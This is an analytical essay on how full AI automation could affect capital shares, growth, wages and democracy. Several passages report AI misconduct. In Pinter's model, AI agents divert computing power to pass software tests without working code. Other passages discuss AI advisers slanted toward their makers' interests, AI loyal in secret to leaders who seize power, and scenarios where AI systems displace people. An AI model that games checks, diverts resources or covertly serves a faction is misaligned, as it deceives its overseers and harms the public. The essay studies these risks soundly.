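Humans could lose their share of capital even if the law protected their property perfectly. If AI systems may own property, those that aim to maximise their returns have no need to spend anything. An AI that started with $1 million, earned 20% a year and reinvested all of it would, after 50 years, be about 77 times as rich as a family that started with the same sum but whose spending limited its growth to 10% a year. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Jan Kulveit adds that a rapid transition would create new kinds of capital, which AI systems would understand before people did. He expects the human share to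 fall to roughly zero.

Governments could refuse to let AI systems own anything. Mowshowitz replies that AI systems would then find it very hard to do business. That seems too strong, since they could trade on behalf of a human owner or a company, as employees do now. But an owner who understood nothing about the business would have to trust the AI's account of it. Trammell and Patel set out to explore what follows from their premises, so leaving some premises unstated doesn't make their reasoning wrong, though it does make it risky to treat their conclusion as a forecast.

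### Whether shares matter if everyone is rich

Some writers would accept even extreme inequality if everyone had plenty. Alexander calculates that if the economy grows 100-fold, $25,000 in the stock market today would become $2.5 million. For people with no capital, a transfer of 1% of the world's wealth would be enough, since that 1% would equal all the wealth that exists now. In the United States, charity already redistributes about 2% of income and government about 25%. Alexander made the point more playfully in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, where the worst case under an oligarchy is owning a moon in some AI billionaire's galaxy.

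The $25,000 would grow to $2.5 million only if the saver left it untouched and public shares grew as fast as the whole economy. A household that lost its wages early and spent $20,000 a year would use up the money within two years. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares, so they would need the transfer. Alexander accepts that a very large group could suffer before the growth arrived, and advises people to have savings ready.

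Mowshowitz mostly shares the view that absolute living standards matter more than relative ones, and would happily accept 1,000 times today's wealth and no ageing while other people owned galaxies. Patel finds such inequality hard to justify even if everyone could spend $10 million a year. The LessWrong post *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* also rejects the idea that a permanent underclass would be tolerable merely because it would be rich by today's standards. It points out that people in the epilogue lose their claims on space because somebody chose a rule that allows them to sell those claims.

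The stronger objection, which Mowshowitz also accepts, is that great wealth buys political power. Alexander's 1% would cost the people who own the rest very little, but they would have to keep paying it, or a government would have to keep making them. The people who received it would have no wages to fall back on if the payments stopped.

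## Can an economy grow without human workers or buyers?

The owners of an automated economy can afford to share their wealth only if the economy keeps growing after most people have stopped earning. A common objection is that it could not keep growing, because people without wages cannot buy what the machines make, so firms would lose their customers, stop investing and produce less.

### When weak demand would shrink an economy

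*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (Imas, 2026) illustrates the objection with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. The workers catch fish and pick coconuts with the owners' equipment, and spend all their wages on this food. Each owner consumes ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. When self-operating nets replace the fishers, the fishers switch to picking coconuts, and the workers' wages buy more fish because fish are now cheaper. Then an automatic harvester replaces the coconut pickers. With no jobs left, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units of food, but the owners want only 200.

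Imas also gives the example of an economy with an output of 100. Households buy 38 units whatever they earn. Beyond these basic purchases, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20 cents. When labour's share of income is 60%, the average is 62 cents, so output settles at 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100. Automation then cuts labour's share to 5%, which lowers average spending to 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Lower prices raise basic purchases only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52, although the machines could make far more than before. To keep output at 100, lower prices would have to double basic purchases.

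This version leaves out what happens to the money that owners don't spend. They would save it, and a firm that borrowed those savings to buy machinery would create demand just as a shopper does. Imas adds investment, starting at 15% of output. After automation, investment would have to exceed 50% of output to keep the economy at its old size. Falling interest rates would normally encourage firms to invest more, but rates cannot fall far below zero. If firms still invest only 15% of output, the economy shrinks to about 37.

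So weak demand shrinks an economy if income moves to people who already have nearly all they want, and firms won't invest what those people save even at the lowest possible interest rate. Imas thinks this is unlikely because automation would probably be gradual, governments would respond, and people keep finding new things to want. Even artificial light, the standard example of a limited want, is debatable. Its real price fell 40,000-fold between 1800 and the 1990s, and although people did not buy 40,000 times as much, a reader of the essay put the increase at about 13,000-fold per person.

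Imas expects weak demand to slow growth but not reverse it. Growth is a poor measure of how people would live, though, since output can rise while those who lost their wages go hungry.

### Machines as customers

Firms and machines can be customers too, buying energy, computing and repairs from one another. They would then form the kind of economy that the mathematician John von Neumann described in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, published in German in 1937 and in English in 1945. Such an economy can grow without any human consumption.

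In von Neumann's model, an economy is a set of processes that turn some goods into others. Production can be circular, as when steel mills need coal and coal mines need steel. Peskin (2019), in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, points out that the model does not distinguish producers from consumers. Workers matter only because they use up food and other necessities, so a miner's dinner is an input, like coal for a furnace. Under full automation, whatever the robots need to run replaces the workers' necessities as an input.

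In a hypothetical economy that makes only robots and power, making a robot uses up 0.4 robots and 0.3 units of power, and making a unit of power uses up 0.3 robots and 0.4 units of power. Nothing lasts longer than a year. Making one of each therefore uses up 0.7 of each. If the economy starts with 100 of each, it can make 100/0.7, or 143, of each by the end of the year. If it reinvests everything, it makes 204 of each the next year, and output keeps growing by 43% a year.

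With more goods, economists put the input requirements in a table, A, and look for a mix of goods x and a growth factor g such that

gAx = x

This year's output is then exactly enough to supply next year's larger production. In the example, g is 1/0.7 and the mix is equal amounts of robots and power. The economy grows if the highest possible g is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

If people take a fifth of all output for themselves, 80 of each good are left as inputs. These produce 114 of each, so growth drops to 14%.

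| Share people take | Annual growth | Output of each good after 10 years | People's share of that output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 3,540 | 0 |
| 10% | 29% | 1,234 | 123 |
| 20% | 14% | 380 | 76 |
| 30% | 0% | 100 | 30 |
| 40% | −14% | 21 | 9 |

Every company in the first row has customers, because robot makers and power companies buy from each other. If robots and power both sell for $1 a unit, the inputs for a unit of either cost 70 cents, and both industries spend their revenue on the next year's inputs. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* describes a 1960 version of the model, by the economist Michio Morishima, that adds purchases by workers and capitalists. Those purchases use up goods that could otherwise have gone into production.

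Growth also depends on the mix of goods. If an economy with 100 robots but only 50 units of power makes equal amounts of both, it can make just 71 of each in the first year, and half its robots stand idle. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) cites "turnpike theorems", which show that the best long-run plans stay close to the path of fastest growth. In practice, a planner would first build more of whatever was scarce.

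### Why anyone would want such growth

Von Neumann's model shows that growth without human buyers is possible, but it doesn't explain why anyone would choose it. Readers of *The AI industrial explosion*, Damon Binder's series on how fast an automated economy could grow, argued about this in the comments. One asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that someone building automated factories on an alien planet could keep doubling them whether or not the native animals wanted the products. The first reader objected that this assumes humans have lost control, because people who still controlled the machines would have no use for so many.

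The point about cars is fair, but owners could want more machines for other reasons. Countries might be in an arms race, and companies might be competing for market share. In Binder's example, two countries start at the same size and could both grow at 80% a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the other's production after two years. Both have a reason to invest even without more shoppers. This is also the best answer to Imas's model, because firms that can profitably build more machines may well invest over half of output.

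AI systems might also buy things for themselves. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports experiments with simulated agents that needed energy to keep operating. The agents produced and traded resources and negotiated over access to opportunities, even though they had no economic instructions. This is weak evidence about real markets, since the experimenters created the scarcity the agents responded to.

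*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots with legal rights become the world's main producers and consumers. Share prices stop tracking human prosperity because the leading industries consist of robots serving robots. Growiec and colleagues describe a milder version in which AI systems respect people's property and build up their own capital alongside a fairly stagnant human economy. If the two economies started at the same size, and the human economy grew by 2% a year and the AI economy by 43%, people would have about 0.1% of total output after 20 years. They would be no poorer than before, but the AI systems would own nearly all the growth.

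### How fast industry could copy itself

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) applies von Neumann's method to real industries. It starts with US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of accounting in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder adds the buildings and equipment each industry uses, then replaces all workers with robots and computing while keeping other technology as it was in 2017.

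If everything is reinvested, the economy doubles in about nine to fourteen months, depending on how many hours a week factories run. That range accounts for construction delays and higher mining costs. The cost of robots hardly slows growth, because it is small compared with the value of their work. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

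An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months, as would the goods and services people received. The robots-and-power economy would collapse if people took half its output, because its inputs last only a year, but most real machines and buildings last much longer. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Most of their investment replaces worn-out equipment, because additional factories would have no workers to run them.

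Binder expects the first doubling to be slower, taking several years, because today's economy has too many consumer services and too few machine tools. Some readers of the series think advanced chips could hold growth back, because chipmaking is so complex and equipment takes so long to arrive. Binder has found no sign of this but admits that the industry categories may be too broad to show it. The objection seems strong for the early years, given how few companies make the best chips and chipmaking machines.

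Binder thinks economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen. A boom would still be possible if a few tasks needed people. If people had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other tasks could move to that one, and output could rise 20-fold before more workers were needed. People would not soon run out of uses for the output either, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production. But most people could buy their share only if somebody gave them an income.

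### When automation can pay for itself

Some of the money for investment now comes from workers' savings, which automation could reduce. "Robots Are Us", a paper by Seth Benzell and colleagues that Imas summarises, models an economy in which young people save from their wages and their savings pay for the next generation's equipment. As software becomes more durable, old code replaces new programmers. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point, with 65% less capital and 25% lower wages. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have plenty of time to react. If people save a much larger share of their wages in the model, living standards rise permanently.

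Benzell's economy saves too little to replace its equipment, whereas the island's owners save more than anyone will invest. Either problem can make automation disappointing, but an economy cannot have both at once.

Edhan and Hellman test for "breakaway" from workers' savings by calculating the surplus

B = s₁Y₁ + s₂Y₂ − T

Y₁ is the income from physical capital, Y₂ is the income from AI workers, and s₁ and s₂ are the fractions of those incomes that the owners save. T is the cost of maintaining all existing machines and AI systems and of automating the next set of tasks. Automation can finance itself when B is zero or more, which can happen while people still do much of the work.

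Owners may be able to finance automation from their own savings at first but later need workers' savings again. Edhan and Hellman assume that automating another 1% of all tasks costs more as fewer tasks remain. If that step costs $4 when half of tasks are automated, it would cost $8 at 75% and $20 at 90%. Suppose output stays at $100, maintenance costs $18 and owners save 40% of their income. For their savings to cover maintenance and the next step, capital and AI would have to earn $55 of the $100 at the halfway point, $65 at 75% and $95 at 90%. Owners can avoid a shortfall if automation raises their income quickly enough or slows down. Edhan and Hellman's model allows for a slower pace as full automation approaches.

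### What would limit growth

Oil would run short early. According to *The AI industrial explosion*, people have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building a second set of the world's factories, buildings and machines would bring that to 70–80%. There isn't enough oil to build five times the current stock. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. An economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years to double.

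Metals are a smaller obstacle at first, because mining is only about 1% of output. Copper is probably the most important. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would take about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. The average ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. In an economy ten times as large, miners would be digging ore that is around 0.15% copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, though the equipment would be somewhat bulkier.

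Building time matters more when growth is fast. In an economy that doubles every ten months, capital tied up for two years in an unfinished factory could have grown about fivefold elsewhere. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and robots working day and night could probably build most factories in three to six months. *The industrial explosion* notes that even fully automated construction would eventually reach a physical limit on its speed.

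Land sets a firmer limit on growth. People use about 18 terawatts of power. Solar panels covering all the land on Earth might supply 6,000 terawatts, about 330 times as much. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in less than nine years, leaving no room for farms. Growth would then have to come from using energy more efficiently or from building beyond Earth.

### Why resource owners would gain

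As the number of machines grows and the amount of land stays fixed, machine owners compete harder for each site. Whether the landowners' share of income rises depends on how easily machines can replace natural resources, which the elasticity of substitution measures, as it does for capital and labour. The table assumes that 5% of income now goes to resource owners and the rest to machine owners. It shows the resource share if the number of machines grows and the supply of resources stays fixed.

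| Elasticity of substitution | Resource share now | With 10 times the machines | With 100 times the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

Substitution is fairly easy at first, as when manufacturers switch from copper to aluminium. It gets harder near the limits, because nothing can replace energy altogether and every machine takes up land. The resource share could therefore stay low through several doublings and then rise steeply. Someone who judged by the first few years might sell land for far too little.

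*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which some goods are cheap to reproduce and others are fixed in supply. As the reproducible goods get cheaper, people have more left to spend on the fixed ones. Owners of the fixed goods also spend part of their income on buying more of them, which raises demand further. People's access to these goods then depends heavily on whether they already own some.

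Food could be scarce even in a rich economy. Bostrom argued that in a very rich economy, even a tiny share of income would be a fortune. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) replies that a tiny share would still buy very little if food production had to compete with other uses of the same resources. If a household's income rises tenfold and the price of food rises twentyfold, the household can buy half as much food as before, however cheap its robots are. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, people starve after landowners find that solar panels earn more than crops. Governments could prevent this by reserving farmland, as long as people still controlled governments.

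### What output would measure

Jan Kulveit, who expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, argued in 2026 that economists make unnoticed assumptions about the period after AGI. They usually assume that consumers are people and that people's preferences are fairly stable and their own. But if AI systems owned capital and had goals, some of their spending should probably count as consumption. AI systems might also change what people want, much as parents change what a five-year-old wants. Kulveit also doubts that AI should be treated as either capital or labour, because people might own AI systems, but the systems could learn and make decisions as workers do.

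Each extra assumption makes a conclusion less likely to hold, just as each extra detail makes a scenario less likely. In Kulveit's example, a conclusion that needs all ten of its assumptions to be true has a 0.6% chance of holding if the assumptions are independent and each has a 60% chance. One reader objected that predictions of explosive growth or a falling labour share still hold even if some consumers are AI systems. That seems right, but it doesn't settle who benefits from the growth.

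Gross domestic product (GDP) would not settle that either. Suppose people buy $100 billion of goods in a year, firms add $200 billion of new machines, and AI systems use $50 billion of electricity on their own projects. If accountants treat the AI systems as equipment, the electricity is a running cost and GDP is $300 billion. If they treat the AI systems as consumers, GDP is $350 billion, though people still consume only $100 billion. Binder measures physical output instead of GDP because automation would disrupt the prices that GDP depends on. Physical output is a good measure of military strength but a poor measure of welfare, because it includes missile factories as well as hospitals.

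*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) proposes judging an automated economy by what people buy, and giving no value to goods that firms use only to make other goods. By that standard, the robots-and-power economy produces nothing of value, even while growing at 43% a year, until people take some of the output. But this standard would ignore the needs of people who have no money to spend. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) would keep GDP as a record of production and add separate accounts of how well people live, partly because GDP ignores distribution and unpaid care. Those accounts would be more useful than purchases if AI systems could influence what people buy.

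## What would competition among AIs select for?

An economy of machines can grow without people, but we cannot tell from its growth what the machines would be like or whom they would serve. If power stays divided among many actors, which is far from certain, and no common rules bind them, the workers, firms and sets of values that gather resources fastest tend to spread.

### Pay when workers can be copied

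In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen to pay once computers could run a working model of a particular person's brain. He later called such models "ems", short for emulations. Suppose an em works as a contract lawyer and somebody offers to fund a copy of her. She might agree if the copy could earn enough, after repaying a loan for its hardware, to find life worth living. While pay stays above that minimum, she has reason to agree to more copies. So pay falls close to the lowest wage that any capable em lawyer will accept. A few ems who reason this way are enough to push pay down that far, as long as they don't collude. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of one person.

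Hanson told Gizmodo that pay in each type of job falls to the cost of running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to attract a second competitor. Suppose the hardware costs $2,000 a year and training a lawyer costs $1 million, to be recovered in one year. Leaving aside the extra, each copy must earn $12,000 if there are 100 copies, but only $2,010 if there are 100,000.

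Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that by the time 1,000 people had been scanned to make brain emulations ("ems"), almost all wages would be no more than about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. Labour's share of income would still rise, because ems count as workers and there would be so many of them. Governments could keep wages higher by limiting copying, but they would need strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance.

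Wages would keep falling as computers got cheaper. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, owners add machine workers until the wage just covers interest and depreciation on the hardware. If the hardware costs $10,000, interest is 15% a year and computer prices fall by 35% a year, the wage is $5,000 a year. Two years later the hardware costs half as much, so the wage is $2,500. Restrepo's accountant kept a steady salary because each extra unit of computing was as useful as the last, which is not true in Hanson's model.

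With numbers Hanson considers conservative, economic growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year once machines can replace people. After ten years of continuous compounding, output would be about 90 times as large, the number of workers nearly 2,900 times as large, and pay per worker 1/32 of what it was. People who kept their share of the capital would still get richer along with the economy.

### Life as an em

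Ems would live in a few dense, hot cities and spend most of their time in virtual reality. They would typically think roughly 1,000 times as fast as people. Hanson expects them to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. "Spurs", copies that begin at the start of a workday and end or retire by its close, would do most of the work. Copies of the 1,000 most productive people would earn most of the wages. After a few centuries of experience, an em would become too inflexible to compete and could retire to a slow existence that costs little to run.

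Low pay would also change what ems value. Lenders would look for capable people with extreme and pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay. An em who disliked being copied would have few descendants, and one who copied itself recklessly would run out of money. Hanson expects the survivors to maximise the long-run financial return of their whole line of copies, and to give up any leisure that doesn't make them more productive. They would probably see the end of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much.

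Hanson does not consider this a disaster. Ems would be poor in that they would have to work most of the time, but they need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain, and their leisure would be spectacular. He expects there to be an enormous number of ems, most of whom would find life worth living. An em who makes copies chooses many poorer lives over one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children. Total wealth would also rise, so governments could tax ems to compensate people who lost their wages.

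The comparison with parents is not very reassuring. If competition selects the minds that accept the worst terms, their acceptance is poor evidence that the terms are good. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a critique for Econlib (2016), expects employers to copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. He also asks why employers wouldn't threaten ems with pain. Hanson answers that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain today, so it probably doesn't work well. Caplan replies that free workers would quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and fear motivated them powerfully.

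Hanson argues that enslaving ems would bring little profit, because free ems would cost hardly more than their hardware. This is a fair point about ordinary employers but less convincing about thieves, who could run millions of copies of one stolen mind, a danger Hanson raised in 1994.

*The Age of Em* assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. That order now looks wrong, since AI already does a large share of some freelance work and nobody has emulated a human brain. The argument about pay still applies, because it holds for any mind that can be copied. The argument that the workers would enjoy their lives is harder to apply to other AI, because it depends on the workers being copies of people.

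### An economy with nobody to benefit

One reader of Caplan's critique asked why anyone would leave self-awareness in an em. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that produces self-awareness and could be cut out without damaging the rest. AI systems designed from scratch might never have it.

This possibility underlies one of Bostrom's worries in *Superintelligence*. Even in a world that began with ems, the ems might hand more and more of their thinking to specialised software until only the software was left. The economy could still be full of technical marvels, but no being in it would be conscious or have any welfare. Bostrom calls this "a Disneyland without children". It would be worse than the robots-and-power economy growing without human customers, because the robots in that economy might at least enjoy something.

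The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), compares consciousness to holidays at a very demanding job, in that competition removes it if workers without it are more efficient. But consciousness might come automatically with any mind that can model itself and the world, in which case competition could not remove it. Carlsmith considers this an open question. He is less hopeful about pleasure and love, because kindness to the weak often brings no competitive advantage, even though cooperation may often bring one.

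### When good values are a handicap

People's values can survive even if people aren't competitive workers. In Carlsmith's example, parents hire a security guard to protect their children, so the guard's work serves the parents' values. AI systems could similarly serve people's values by earning money and fighting off rivals on their behalf.

This would be enough if good values carried no disadvantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is roughly that they don't, because an actor with good values can copy whatever its rivals do to gain resources and differ only in how it uses them. Carlsmith's main counterexample is an actor with what he calls "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, a strategy that an actor who wanted to use the galaxy for anything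 else would not copy.

An actor with good values might also lose for more ordinary reasons. It might refuse to lie, steal or use methods that cause suffering, have frail humans to protect, or stop to think while others rush ahead. A locust could also emerge without anyone creating it on purpose. A company or AI that starts to value growth for its own sake gains a small advantage over those that want growth for a reason, so competition pushes everyone in that direction.

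Carlsmith admits that locusts are a slightly unfair example, because he chose the values most likely to win. Some possible set of values could probably beat good ones, so the practical question is whether such a rival would arise and how large its advantage would be.

### Could good values keep up?

An actor that cares about the distant future can save as much as a locust does and spend later. If both start with equal wealth, earn 20% a year and reinvest everything, their shares never change. If the actor instead spends 1% of its wealth each year while the locust still reinvests everything, the actor's share falls from 50% to 30% after 100 years and to 0.02% after 1,000. Saving therefore works only for goals that can wait, unlike feeding people who are alive now. An actor that spent nothing for centuries might also come to value saving for its own sake.

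Spending is much less of a handicap if it pays for fixed needs. Suppose each actor starts with wealth of 100 and the good one spends 5 a year on the people it protects, however rich it becomes. With a return of r a year, this is equivalent to giving up 5/r at the start and investing the rest as a locust would.

| Annual return | Starting wealth needed to fund the spending forever | Good actor's long-run share |
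|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 0% |
| 10% | 50 | 33% |
| 20% | 25 | 43% |
| 50% | 10 | 47% |

Looking after people is therefore cheap when growth is fast, provided their demands do not grow with the economy. This argument seems the most promising reply for the first decades after full automation. Returns would fall once land and energy ran short, but by then meeting people's fixed needs would take only a tiny part of the actor's wealth.

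A much poorer actor could survive if defence takes fewer resources than attack. If seizing territory takes ten times the resources of defending it, an actor can hold off a locust up to ten times as rich. The actor that spends 1% of its wealth each year would keep more than a tenth of the locust's wealth for about 275 years. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, because attackers have to travel so far, and estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose only about 20% of the future's value. But the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets, and some weapons might set off chain reactions. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident that defence has the advantage. Distance also gives no protection on Earth, where rival AI systems would share power grids and networks.

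AI systems might also be better than people at making binding agreements. Suppose two actors dispute resources worth 100. The stronger would win a war 70% of the time, but the war would destroy 30 of the 100. Fighting is worth 49 on average to the stronger actor and 21 to the weaker, so both would prefer a 60–40 split that neither could later break. Carlsmith expects such agreements to prevent many arms races and other wasteful contests, including races for resources in space. The agreements would not work with a locust that enjoys building weapons or burning resources, because peace would take away what it wants.

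The remaining option is to stop locusts from arising or growing powerful. That would take much foresight and control, and the controllers might become tyrants or halt all progress. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would need some such limits. He also warns against assuming that a locust world would be empty. Locusts would have to be clever enough to build spaceships, and their world might be as diverse as nature and share much of its cruelty.

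### When markets restrain misaligned AI

Someone in Carlsmith's audience objected that market competition often rewards goodness, because companies have to give customers what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve customers in proportion to their money, so competition rewards goodness only if the customers with money want good things. A related question is whether market prices can restrain an AI that works partly for itself.

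Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that hand their computing power to AI agents. Each agent does useful work with some of it and diverts the rest, b, to a task its owner doesn't want, such as passing software tests without writing software that works. The agent maximises

m × profit + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

Here m is the fraction of profits that owners expect to keep after a possible disaster, ψ is how much the agent cares about the unwanted task, and b₀ determines how quickly that task becomes less rewarding.

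Prices limit how much computing power the agents divert, because useful AI and human workers complement each other. If agents everywhere divert computing power, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI then earns more profit, which gives the agents a reason to return to useful work. If ψ is small enough, they divert nothing, so a misaligned AI does not necessarily misbehave.

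Diverting computing power to the unwanted task also makes a disaster more likely. A disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' reward from that task, so agents that expect one divert more, which makes it more likely still. In one of Pinter's examples, the same economy can settle with agents diverting either 3% or 87% of computing power. The probability of a disaster, which would destroy 99% of output, is about 14% in the first case and 99% in the second.

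Firms in the model usually buy too much AI because none of them accounts for the extra risk it creates for the others. With two industries, they can instead buy too little. If AI produces more devices, software becomes scarcer and more valuable, and software agents may return to useful work. In the one-industry model, moving some spending from AI capacity to checking the agents' work improves welfare. Putting many firms' agents under one controller could help or hurt. The controller would care more about a disaster that hit all its clients, but it would also take into account that diversion keeps their wage bills down.

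Pinter asked four AI models to estimate realistic values. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1–7% of computing power and that the chance of a disaster during the year in question is 0.1–1.3%. Two of the 36 scenarios they supplied imply chances of 68% and 83%. These are guesses by AI models about how AI agents would behave, so they are very weak evidence.

The restraint from wages would disappear under full automation, because there would be no workers whose pay could fall. It also works only on agents that care about their owner's profit. A locust does not, so lower wages would give it no reason to stop.

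Pinter's main model also keeps the agents' goals fixed, but competition could change them. If owners copied the agents that earned the most and deleted the rest, agents that did useful work would spread. If agents could use diverted computing power to copy themselves, the ones that diverted the most might spread instead.

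## Would people keep political power if their work were not needed?

Governments could restrain competing AI systems, and in a democracy citizens choose the government. But governments may listen to citizens because they need their work as well as their votes. Rulers have always needed many people to grow food, fight wars, collect taxes and keep order. These people can strike, desert or quietly disobey, which gives them leverage. If machines did the work instead, people would lose this leverage and might later lose the political rights it helped them win.

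Most warnings about politics after full automation assume that people's political power depends on their work being needed. This is partly a claim about history, so it can be checked against past cases.

### Why elites shared power

States first appeared about 5,000 years ago, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last 200 years. A few small states in ancient Greece were close to democratic, but only for a couple of centuries. Modern democracy has lasted about as long, so its age alone is weak evidence that it would survive a huge economic change.

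Britain's elite extended the vote to more people in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich gave votes to people who would tax them because they feared revolution. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The elite could have promised money instead, but they would have had no reason to keep paying once the threat had passed. Giving poor people the vote made the promise believable because they could then set taxes themselves.

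For example, suppose that in their model 80% of people are poor and earn 50 a year, while the other 20% earn 300, so the average is 100. The government can tax income at up to 40%, and it divides the revenue equally. At 40%, a poor person ends up with 70. A revolution would destroy half the economy and leave each poor person with 62.5 a year. The poor therefore prefer democracy to revolution, but prefer revolution to a single payment followed by a return to 50.

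If people value next year's income at 90% of this year's, the elite can avoid giving them the vote only if the threat of revolution is present in at least 58% of years, because a frequent threat makes the elite's payments reliable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany's rulers, who faced Europe's largest left-wing party, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century but kept real power from voters until 1919.

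In this model, poor people have power because they can seize or wreck the economy, whether or not anyone needs their work. Losing their jobs would make revolution more tempting, since they would have less to lose. Robot soldiers and police that could defeat any revolt would remove the threat, and the elite would then give the poor nothing. Automating the army may therefore matter more for democracy than automating office work.

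The model also assumes that the elite can never take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by arguing that people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. But that difficulty also depends on people's ability to resist.

### How well the premise fits the evidence

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews several other reasons why elites might have shared power. Leaders found it easier to raise mass armies if they offered soldiers political rights, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Factory owners also gained from educated workers, so schools for the poor helped the rich too. Automation would weaken both reasons.

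Elites would also have more to fear from democracy. Factories are harder to divide up than farmland, and their owners can threaten to build elsewhere, so industrial elites could accept democracy more easily than landowners could. If most voters lived on government payments, they would have a strong reason to demand much larger payments, and paying for their schooling would no longer raise profits.

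In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examines 270 episodes of democratisation since 1800 and doubts that rulers usually chose democracy. Between 22% and 39% of cases, depending on the definition of democratisation, fit at least one theory of deliberate choice, such as preventing revolution or raising an army. Rulers' mistakes contributed to 67–85% of cases. In Chile, for example, Augusto Pinochet overestimated his popularity and lost a vote that he had called.

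Direct tests of the revolution theory give mixed results. Treisman cites a study of 16 Western democratisations that found significant evidence for it in only two. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2011) tested the theory on Europe between 1820 and 1938. According to Treisman, it found that countries extended the vote more often after revolutionary events anywhere on the continent.

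The record therefore supports a weaker version of the premise. Popular leverage often made democracy possible, but it rarely fully explains why a country became democratic. That is only mildly comforting, because AI could also help rulers avoid the mistakes that have led to democracy. A dictator with good forecasts would be less likely to call a vote he was going to lose. Such mistakes also bring democracy only if somebody is strong enough to take advantage of them.

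Keeping democracy may be easier than winning it. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and von Knebel cites an estimate that becoming democratic raises income per person by about 20%. But part of that gain may come from educated people who are free to innovate. If AI did the innovating, a dictatorship with the same AI might do just as well. AI could also help dictators with a traditional weakness, their poor information about their own countries.

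### When a small group takes power

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, by the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar, gives a reason why AI could help a small group gain largely unchecked power. Big projects have needed many workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Leaders have had to convince their workers that the project was at least acceptable, but they would not have to convince obedient AI systems.

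Suppose an illegal seizure of power needs the help of 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and only ten people need to cooperate, the chance is 90%. Real people influence each other, and a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out. But the example shows why a seizure of power is much easier when it needs fewer people.

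AI systems could also refuse to take part in a coup, but thousands of copies of one model would probably all make the same decision. Whether anyone inside the government resists could then depend on how one developer trained one model. A model that puts the law above its commander's orders might be a better safeguard than human soldiers, but if it is loyal to a president or a company's executives, openly or in secret, there may be no safeguard.

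80,000 Hours also describes slower ways to gain power without a coup. A few people could become rich enough to buy influence or bypass the government. They could also shape what everyone else knows. In the profile's fictional scenario, a company called Apex AI supplies the advisers, economic models and security systems of a council that oversees American AI. The president tries to block a merger that would give the company control of 60% of the computing power used for US AI, but the council's models predict economic collapse and the president's proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, but those advisers run on the merging companies' models and give answers that favour it.

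Elections could continue throughout. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that candidates might compete by offering voters material benefits, while a handful of people decided foreign policy and investment. According to Qureshi's summary of the interview, Hadshar also said that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed and might not cope with vast AI workforces. For example, a court that takes two years to hear a case offers little protection if the situation changes every week.

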